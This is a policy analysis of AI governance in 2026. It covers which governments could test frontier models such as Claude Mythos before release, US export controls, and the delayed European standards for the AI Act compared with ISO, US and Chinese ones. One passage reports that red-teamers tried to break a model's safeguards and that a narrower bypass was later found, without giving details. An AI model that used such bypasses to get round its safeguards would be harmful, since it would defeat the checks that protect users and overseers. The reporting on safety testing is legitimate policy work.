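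The Commission also has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 staff in the evaluation unit just before the power took effect. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was gaining 38 people to monitor companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission's claim to access is also weakest before release, when UK AISI's tests are most useful, because the AI Act covers models that companies put on the EU market.

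Other governments depend on partners. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their May 2024 agreement on AI testing. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and testing methods. Britain and Canada will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. But they promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the agreement gives Canada no right to use a model that a developer has lent to UK AISI.

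Poland's national research institute, NASK, has an agreement with OpenAI. According to The Standard, the two will "explore ways to evaluate" increasingly capable systems, look for vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards. Its report does not mention access to models before release. The value of both Canada's and Poland's agreements will depend on what the partner later chooses to share.

### Who could test Claude Mythos

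In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company did not release it to the public. It admitted selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, put their number at roughly 200, including the US government. Anthropic later released further versions. The two foreign public bodies whose access is best documented fared as follows:

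| Model | UK AISI | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Tested it before the launch | No confirmed test |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Tested it and published findings | Began testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Had no access before the launch | Had no access as of 10 September |

UK AISI published its assessment of the preview in April. The preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had already acted on the findings.

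Other European governments knew much less. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports on a Politico survey of officials at eight national cyber agencies. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, which had explained how the model worked but had not let the agency test it. Some of the other seven may never have asked for access, so the survey doesn't show that Anthropic turned them away.

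The EU asked for access, and in late May Anthropic offered it to ENISA. The two sides then argued for months about the type and scope of that access. According to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, one question was how much access Anthropic would get to European systems while ENISA used the model. The EU therefore had its own systems to protect, and the delay can't be blamed on Anthropic alone.

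On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter restricting exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards that had gone on general sale three days earlier. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or transfer it to any foreign person, including people inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers.

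The government's reasons are only partly public. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, and maintained that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, which may have shaped its account.

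Some early users, including the American firms Cisco and Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, but ENISA got no access. Chatham House says the EU lost access that Anthropic had offered days earlier, while Outlook Business reports that ENISA had an invitation but could not take it up. The Outlook Business account is more likely, because ENISA had told the Financial Times that the terms were not yet settled. It is unclear whether UK AISI could keep using the preview.

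The Commerce Department soon eased its controls, starting with American users. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on general sale a day later. But foreign institutions still had no assured access to Mythos, as Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports. After five months of EU talks, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, but Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not get. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

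### The dispute over British access

UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get it. British officials feared a broader shift towards protectionism among American companies. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision.

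Three weeks later there was evidence of pressure from Washington. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

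If so, the policy could explain why Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. But a British government spokesperson told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in the same week. The public evidence doesn't settle why the two models were treated differently. The Americans may have finished reviewing Astra in time for the British to test it, or Anthropic may have been more cautious than OpenAI after its experience in June.

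On 12 October Narayan announced that UK AISI would keep its early access and said his government had worked closely with the Americans to secure it. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models but more cautious about whether the arrangement would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

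Stan notes that the announcement reversed the American request for White House checks to come first. It came less than three weeks after Politico's report, so the dispute was a delay rather than a lasting coordination failure. But the 22 September models were already on sale, and it was too late to repeat pre-release tests on them.

Observers disagreed about what the episode meant for Britain. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset, and he called a British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considered the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a worrying precedent and said UK AISI has more capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the United States loses a capable second tester when it excludes Britain. This may help explain why the Americans gave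 way, and it gives Britain some bargaining power, but only while CAISI remains smaller.

### Would one joint facility do better?

Governments are currently building separate test facilities, although several could pay for one, staff it together and share its results. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an additional £120 million for UK AISI in October 2026, and according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is setting up its own secure test environments.

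A joint facility would save the most money on building tests, which soon become too easy. UK AISI had to replace its April network with harder ones, and models solved the hardest of these months earlier than planned. If ten governments each tried to keep up, they would pay for much of the same work ten times. Sharing the test runs themselves would save little if each run costs about $50.

Smaller states would gain more from a joint facility. Anthropic took months to agree terms with the EU, which has 27 member states and the power to fine it. A small country negotiating alone is unlikely to do better, and a developer may not have time to negotiate with dozens of them. Through a joint facility, a small country could take part in tests under terms the developer had agreed once with all the members.

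The Mythos case gives much less reason to expect that the facility would have a model to test. In June, every foreign staff member at a facility in the United States would have needed a licence, and sending the model to a facility anywhere else would have been an export. Separate institutes were no better protected from the order, but pooling their staff and money would not have helped.

A joint testing facility would have trouble getting access to models even if the United States joined. In September, US officials wanted to examine new models before any foreigner did. In a joint facility, they would have to give up going first for every member, not just Britain, or review each model at home first, which would mean keeping the national facility that the joint one was supposed to replace. Without the United States, members would depend on developers' consent or European law for access. Preston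 Byrne, an American lawyer, linked Britain's regulation of online speech to its trouble getting access, which suggests that some Americans might resist a foreign testing body backed by even more governments.

European law could provide a right of access, but this could reduce developers' trust. A company may be more willing to lend a model that has no safeguards to an institute that can't punish it than to one whose results could lead to a fine. Before appointing an independent expert, the Commission must also consider any contracts between that expert and a developer over at least the previous twelve months. A joint facility that normally tested models under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI might therefore have trouble qualifying to test the same companies' models for the Commission.

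The risk of leaks is a weaker objection to a joint facility than it first appears. If ten governments hold the same secrets and each has a 2% chance a year of leaking something serious, the chance of at least one such leak in a year is about 18%. Ten national institutes with equal access would carry the same risk, and a single site with one set of rules might be easier to guard. The joint facility does worse when compared with the present arrangement, in which very few governments get the most sensitive models at all. Developers and the US government will probably make this second comparison.

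Relying on a single facility would also expose every member to its mistakes. Anthropic says that UK AISI, the US government and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before it went on sale, and that none found a method that worked generally. But within days of the launch, someone told the government about a narrower technique. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious it was, but the episode supports having many testers who don't all follow the same plan.

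Governments could get much of the benefit by building some tests together while keeping their own testers, as Britain and the United States did in 2024. Early access would still be hard to secure. The University of Surrey, presenting a paper on the events of June, recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with one another rather than rely on commercial contracts. The guarantees would have to cover cases where Washington invokes national security, as it did for the June order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that more such orders may follow.

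## The late European standards for the AI Act

The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, and the first standard with legal effect came three years and five months later, in October 2026. The other main standards were still unfinished late in 2026, and by then the EU had postponed the part of the AI Act that relied on them. These delays occurred even though European governments do not need access to American models to write standards, and the EU's members had already agreed on the law that the standards would support.

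The standards cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. General-purpose models have a separate code of practice. With common standards, a company in Portugal could show inspectors in Finland that its system is lawful by following a document that experts from both countries had a chance to shape.

### From request to presumption

Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. Work on these standards begins when the European Commission sends a standardisation request listing the legal requirements to cover. For the AI Act, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the law).

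The request went to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. Their joint committee, JTC 21, had existed since June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards body. Its working groups write the drafts and deal with comments. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They attend meetings, explain the law and point out where a draft departs from it, but they don't vote or write the text.

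Once a draft is ready, the national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment. Normally they then take a Formal Vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish it.

The Commission next compares the published standard with the law and with its own request. Its checklist covers whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible, according to its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex shows which clause covers which legal requirement. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

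Once a standard is cited, companies that follow it get a presumption of conformity, which means they no longer have to prove that they meet the requirements it covers. An authority that doubts they do must prove otherwise. Using the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't use it has to work out for itself what, for example, adequate logging means, and can't be sure that the authorities will agree.

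A standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the first cited standard, EN 18286 on quality management, gives this presumption for Article 17 of the AI Act. A company that follows it when building recruitment software is presumed to have the required procedures for design, documentation and monitoring, but the software itself is not yet presumed to be accurate.

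### The missed dates

The Commission made its first request for standards 14 months before the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal. The original deadline was April 2025, according to slides that JTC 21's secretary presented to national officials that September (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). JTC 21 missed both that deadline and the planned date of August 2025 reported in Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*.

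In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure, scope and fit with one another. A few months later the Commission replaced its request for standards with one based on the final Act and set a new deadline of August 2026. The first duties for high-risk systems were due to begin that month, so companies would have had no time to prepare even if the committee had delivered on time. By September the secretary expected only the first standards to be ready in the second half of 2026.

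At a meeting on 14 to 16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided on measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small drafting group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, there would be no Formal Vote, and JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

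In November the committee met in Copenhagen and presented a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission also promised to assess each draft before its public enquiry. This adds a step but can prevent a standard from being rejected after publication. The Commission had already found so many problems in the cybersecurity draft that it was being rewritten.

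The table compares the plans of December 2025 with the latest public information. Most of the latest information comes from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet by Luxembourg's standards body. Slovenia issued two of the drafts, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on 1 July, which suggests that they had reached the public enquiry or were close to it. The prefix "pr" marks a draft standard.

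| Standard | Plan or position in December 2025 | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | In public enquiry until 22 January 2026 | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Draft due in mid-December | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | National draft issued in Slovenia, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and -3, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry from 23 January 2026, in one document with logging | In development, July 2026 |
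| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Under revision after the Commission's review | National draft issued in Slovenia, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and 18284, bias and datasets | Working drafts due by early 2026 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285, conformity assessment | Enquiry by February 2026 | In development, July 2026 |

A draft standard on accuracy and robustness was due to enter enquiry on 11 February 2026. Luxembourg's list, which covers only major projects, has no separate entry for it.

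Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October. Arthur Cox's summary of 2 December mentions no other cited standard. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that takes part in JTC 21, says in *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) that the rest are expected by early 2027. The late 2026 target has therefore slipped again for every main standard except EN 18286.

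### Why it took so long

Much of the delay came from a deadline that was too short. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, a European standard takes six years on average. The Commission's first request allowed about two, and for most of that time the experts were working from an unfinished law. EN 18286 took less time than the average standard, counted from the request.

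Standards in other fields have been late too. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and follows the AI standards closely, cites a cement standard whose revision has taken over a decade, as well as standards for medical devices, machinery and the cybersecurity of radio equipment. He suggests that AI may be a little "harder" to standardize than cement. An unrealistic deadline can't explain why some AI drafts moved faster than others, though, and these differences help in judging the other explanations.

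The committee's own officials stress its size when explaining the delay. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, counts hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls JTC 21 the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in the field has seen. About 200 people registered for the Copenhagen meeting alone. According to the secretary's slides, many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. Late in 2025, the working group on risk management was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft. To save time, it had set aside material for a catalogue of risks and planned to return to it in 2026.

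But the same working group also produced EN 18286, the only finished standard. A large membership evidently slows a draft most when the members disagree about its content. EN 18286 covers quality management, which is familiar from other industries. By contrast, in December 2025, more than two years after the request, the risk management group was still clarifying which entities its standard would apply to.

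The work on datasets and bias better supports the view that the law demands something new. Smith notes that the EU asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. The experts had to define how to measure whether a dataset is representative and how biased a system is, and neither document had reached the working-draft stage by December 2025. The demand for reproducible tests makes this harder, as the AI institutes found in their joint exercises. The Commission also ruled that an existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, did not meet the Act's requirements, so the committee could not just adopt it.

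The Commission mainly blames a shortage of technical expertise. The committee has hundreds of experts, but commenting on a draft takes much less work than writing one. While the risk management group was dealing with its 400 requests, the dataset standard needed more contributions, according to the December newsletter.

Standards bodies don't normally pay the people who write their standards, so an expert needs an employer or a grant. In a January presentation, ETUC (2026) complained that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. EU money helps a little. One programme, StandICT.eu, has given over €7 million to more than 900 experts working on digital standards of all kinds, an average of less than €8,000 each. Relying on employers creates a free-rider problem, because every provider of high-risk AI will benefit from a good dataset standard whether or not it lends the committee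 an engineer for a year.

It is much less clear that companies caused the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that a few large companies dominate the work. WITNESS also says that the people in the room are overwhelmingly company representatives. But the Commission cites a questionnaire of the committee's experts showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half.

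Both descriptions could be true. A questionnaire that counts people doesn't measure how much drafting each one does, and someone listed as "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients. However, Small Business Standards, an association for small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has publicly welcomed the quality management standard and says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed to the text from the beginning.

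Even if large companies dominate, they don't necessarily want delay. Delay benefits a company that would rather have no high-risk duties, but one that expects the duties to apply soon wants a standard that makes compliance cheaper and safer. Company influence explains the content of the standards more convincingly than their timing.

There is little evidence on national differences because the committee's minutes are confidential. The secretary asked national bodies to ensure that their comments were of high quality and reflected a national consensus, which suggests that some had not done so. Yet the national bodies did agree on quality management. The best-supported explanations for the delay are an unrealistic deadline set by the Commission, requirements that nobody had standardised before, and too few people to write the standards.

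### The dispute over the shortcut

The October measures were controversial within the committee. Smith reports heated debates over working methods, participation rules and governance, and thinks they reflect a tension between speed and broad consensus.

The case against the shortcut rests on the standards bodies' own rules, which provide for a public enquiry followed by a Formal Vote. Consensus in this field means that the committee tries to resolve serious objections before it publishes, even if not everyone agrees in the end. Under the October measures, a small group could write a text that the working groups saw only near the end. A serious objection raised in the enquiry might then not be resolved until the second edition, even though companies could already rely on the first for a presumption of conformity.

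CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are exceptional and temporary. The drafting group consists of people who were already doing the work, the working groups still see each draft before the enquiry, and the enquiry remains open to everyone. They say the decision balances timely delivery with their duty to be inclusive and transparent and to work by consensus.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about who writes the drafts, but it is less convincing on the comments. A national body that likes most of a draft but has found a serious mistake must either oppose the whole text or trust that the next edition will correct it. Giving parties one fewer chance to block speeds up the process, because they have less power to hold out for better terms, but it also removes a chance to correct errors. The Commission's assessment can partly make up for this, since its officials look for conflicts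 with the law, but they are less likely to notice that a test is impractical for a small hospital.

Trade unions and consumer groups lose less from the missing vote than national bodies do, because they never had a vote. They have a right to give an opinion, which ETUC describes as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". To influence the result, they have to persuade national bodies, and ETUC says it doesn't have 34 experts to send to them. Working group discussions are these groups' best opportunity to change a text, and the shortcut reduces those discussions.

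### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Outsiders have trouble judging these claims because they can't see who sits on the committee. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. It also asked for access to the committee's minutes and working documents.

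The legal argument draws on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and emphasised that the Commission must monitor how they are made. In March 2024 it held that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if the finished standard is law, the public should also know who wrote it.

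The Commission disagreed in its reply of February 2026. It argued that the 2024 judgment doesn't cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. It also argued that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Commission said it didn't hold the agendas, minutes or affiliations the group requested, although five officials in its AI Office unit can open the committee's online folders. The standards bodies' platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and under their code of conduct participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

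The Commission made a stronger point about conflicts of interest. The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict. Such rules would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider from JTC 21, and the committee, which is already short of technical knowledge, would lose much of what it has. But it is possible to publish the names of the companies without excluding their engineers.

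The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter dated 30 April, notes that the court has taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced her non-binding request of 27 November for the Commission to improve transparency.

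More openness could slow the committee down if experts became more guarded, or if every compromise set off a public campaign. It could also speed up the work by showing earlier which countries or companies object to a draft and why. JTC 21 already tells the public more than most committees through its website and regular newsletters, which describe the state of each draft in useful detail but rarely record who disagreed with whom.

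### How the delay changed the law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties until the necessary standards and other support were available. This was part of a package of simplifications called the Digital Omnibus. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bears the date of 8 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates:

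| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun. It delayed the duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for products. During this time, people affected by these systems go without the protection they were due to receive under the Act in 2026. This gap results directly from the missing standards, though the EU could also have let the duties begin and left companies to prove compliance in their own way. A Commission spokesman had said in April 2025 that providers could still develop high-risk systems without standards, which would merely make compliance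 much easier.

Postponement can weaken the pressure to agree. In 2025, a company that held out against a draft it disliked risked facing the duties in August 2026 without a standard. The Omnibus made holding out much easier by delaying the high-risk duties until the end of 2027. The Commission's original idea of tying the duties to the standards carried a greater danger, because anyone who wanted to avoid the duties would have had a reason to delay the committee's work. With fixed dates, a company that holds up a standard risks facing the duties without it.

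The timetable gives only weak evidence that the committee relaxed. After the Commission's proposal, the logging draft slipped by several months, and the remaining standards moved from late 2026 to early 2027. But the committee had already fallen more than a year behind while the original dates still applied and pressure was greatest. If it had mainly lacked pressure, it would have finished more of the standards then. Pressure can make people drop an objection, but it can't supply a good measure of bias or engineers to write the dataset standard.

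EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. If the other standards appear in March 2027 and take equally long, companies will have less than six months to adapt before December. A further delay would raise the question of a second postponement, and some participants may now expect one. Relying on that would be risky, because the first postponement took eight months to pass and came into force in the last week before the deadline.

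### The Commission's unused fallback

The Commission could have ended the wait by writing the rules itself. Article 41 of the AI Act allows it to adopt common specifications when suitable harmonised standards are missing, and companies that follow the specifications also get a presumption of conformity. In theory, this fallback could make the committee agree sooner, because members who fail to compromise would lose control of the text.

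The Commission's power to adopt common specifications works as a threat only if the members believe the Commission would use it. In April 2025 its spokesman mentioned only "temporary alternative solutions" that would give providers guidance. In its reply to the Ombudsman in February 2026, the Commission said it was not planning common specifications, though it might issue guidance to fill gaps. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment, but it hardly used the power as a threat against delay.

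The Commission's stated reason for not stepping in was that standardisation reflects the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. There are practical reasons too. The review of February 2025 took about a dozen officials, and writing the standards would take many more. The Commission would also need much of the same outside expertise that it says is in short supply, from people who might resent seeing their committee overruled. The case for stepping in weakened further once the Omnibus had moved the duties to December 2027.

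In October 2026 the Commission proposed a general reform of EU standard-setting, which would clarify when it may use common specifications and set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests. The reform would also bring in other standards organisations in urgent cases and let companies use interim results to show conformity. The Commission aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, which is still twice as long as it first gave JTC 21. The Parliament and the Council still have to approve the reform, so it will probably come too late for most of the AI standards now being prepared.

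## European, international and American standards that do not match

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that the Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. The standard describes how organisations should manage their work with AI, and companies soon began to seek certificates for it. A company that wants a 42001 certificate and a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act now has to follow both 42001 and EN 18286.

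### Whose risk, and what gets assessed

ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to the same family as ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. An organisation that follows it sets a policy on AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, chooses controls and audits itself. According to the summary in Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the standard helps an organisation develop or use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives".

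*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. Their definitions of risk also differ. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, while ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad.

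Suppose recruitment software wrongly ranks older applicants too low. For its maker, the risk is lawsuits and lost customers, and it may be small if the applicants never learn why they were rejected. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if it costs the company nothing.

Like the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their systems could affect individuals and society. But under the standard, an organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and can leave out listed controls if it gives reasons. A provider under the Act also judges which risks are acceptable, but it must base that judgement on the effects on health, safety and fundamental rights, and an authority can overrule it.

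The two standards also have different aims. A 42001 certificate covers how an organisation works. The AI Act draws on European product safety rules, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains, and regulates each system that goes on the market. EN 18286 is also a management standard, so an assessor still looks at procedures, but those procedures have to produce lawful products. The October 2025 draft, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, equates quality with compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers. One chapter covers the design, testing and documentation of a product, and another covers what happens after the sale.

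A third difference concerns the authorities. Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the law, a system for monitoring products in use, and procedures for reporting serious incidents. The European draft has a clause on each. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for a plan for informing users about incidents and includes a general expectation that organisations meet their legal duties. That expectation can't support a presumption of conformity, because a company would then be presumed to obey the law on the grounds that it follows a standard that calls for obeying the law.

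The JRC concluded that 42001 was "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act, but that the new standard could refer to some of 42001's clauses. The JRC is part of the Commission, so its opinion is not really independent, although the wording of the two standards supports it. The committee borrowed less from 42001 than the JRC suggested. The October 2025 draft has no normative references (other documents that a user must also follow), and its comparison with 42001 is in an annex that imposes no requirements.

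### How Europe takes over international texts

The Vienna Agreement of 1991 links CEN with ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 links CENELEC with IEC. Under both, the European body can adopt a finished international standard, or the two bodies can develop one in parallel, with one leading and both voting on the result. Each national body must then publish the European standard unchanged as a national standard, so a single text can apply across Europe and in many other countries.

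JTC 21 has used both routes. Its internal dashboard of August 2024, which ETUC published in a newsletter, explains that the committee builds on international work wherever possible to limit divergence and save time. It shows these routes for some of the main subjects:

| Subject | Route in August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Concepts and terminology | Adopted ISO/IEC 22989 |
| Guidance on risk management | Adopted ISO/IEC 23894 |
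| Logging | Parallel development, ISO leading |
| Categories of transparency information | Parallel development, ISO leading |
| Requirements for risk management | European text |
| Quality management | European text |
| Managing bias | European text |

Europe adopted international vocabulary and guidance but mostly wrote its own requirements. The same newsletter reports that JTC 21 had declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context". The split is visible even in the committee's work on bias, where by 2025 it had also adopted an international specification for treating unwanted bias in some machine-learning tasks (ETUC, 2025).

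The two agreements could not settle the matter because they only govern how an international text becomes a European standard, and the Commission decides separately whether that standard gives a presumption of conformity. The dashboard already showed in 2024 that the Commission would not accept 42001 for this purpose. Europe adopted it anyway in March 2026, as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. A company can now follow 42001 as a European standard, but this gives it no presumption of conformity. The adopted guidance on risk management does not give the presumption either because, as the JRC points out, a document that contains only recommendations cannot support it.

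The Commission had left room from the beginning to depart from international standards. In its 2024 slides, it told the standards bodies to draw on ISO and IEC, but without compromising on what it called "EU values and specificities". JTC 21's mandate, as quoted by Portail Qualité, is to support primarily EU legislation, policies, principles and values.

EU law allows standards bodies to adapt an international text, but to make ISO/IEC 42001 fit, they would have had to change its definition of risk and add the missing duties. The result would have kept the international number but been a European standard in substance. A common text was more likely on risk management, where JTC 21 could have negotiated a shared core and put the European requirements in an annex.

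It is less certain that working together would have saved time. Adam Leon Smith, who edited the European quality management draft, noted in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the draft had overtaken the joint standard on logging on the way to a public enquiry. The experts on logging had reached consensus but were still waiting for the ballot to open.

### The American route

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so American standards don't have to serve as proof of compliance with one. NIST publishes voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and lets organisations decide how much of each they need. NIST has also published a crosswalk, a table that matches parts of the framework to parts of ISO/IEC 42001.

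NIST AI 800-2 is narrower, covering automated benchmarks for language models, which are tests that a program can run and score. CAISI, the AI institute within NIST, published a draft in January 2026. It explains how to choose an objective and a suitable benchmark, run the test, and analyse and report the results. The international Network's guidance covered the same subjects six months later. AI 800-2 sets no pass mark and offers no certification.

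AI 800-2 is a poor substitute for EN 18286 because it covers how to carry out one kind of test, not whether a company has proper procedures for testing its products. It could still supplement the European standard. A provider could use the American guidance to test a language model inside its recruitment software and include the results in its European documentation, but it would still have to explain why those results are relevant to whether the software harms applicants.

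NIST also tries to influence international standards before the committees settle on a text. In 2025 it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it writes using suggestions from anyone interested and offers to standards bodies as a starting point. The first subjects were the documentation of models and datasets, and methods for testing AI systems. A zero draft lets people contribute who can't sit on a committee for years. It also gives the American side the advantage of writing first, though experts from other countries can rewrite or reject the text.

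### The Chinese standards

China has taken part in international work on AI standards from the start. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, SC 42, held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, with an American secretariat. Chinese experts have since led projects on computational methods and knowledge engineering. The American government regards some of China's participation as a threat. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

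China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a national standard in 2024, but wrote its own rules for generative AI. Faveri and colleagues say Chinese regulation concentrates on national security and the government's values, while Western frameworks stress individual rights. The safety requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued in February 2024 fit this description. Their list of 31 risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", and also includes discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights.

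The Chinese requirements are unusually exact. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 of them. The provider must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of sampled questions that it should refuse and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. In 2025 a national standard, GB/T 45654, took over this role. It is formally voluntary, but providers have good reason to follow it because they must pass a safety assessment before they offer many generative services to the public.

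European standards are unlikely to set figures like these for all high-risk systems. The JRC thinks it may be impossible to set accuracy measures and thresholds for every such system, and wants standards to set out how providers should choose and justify their own. A Chinese pass rate would be little help to a European inspector, who may not consider the same answers acceptable.

### A contest over switching costs, or different laws?

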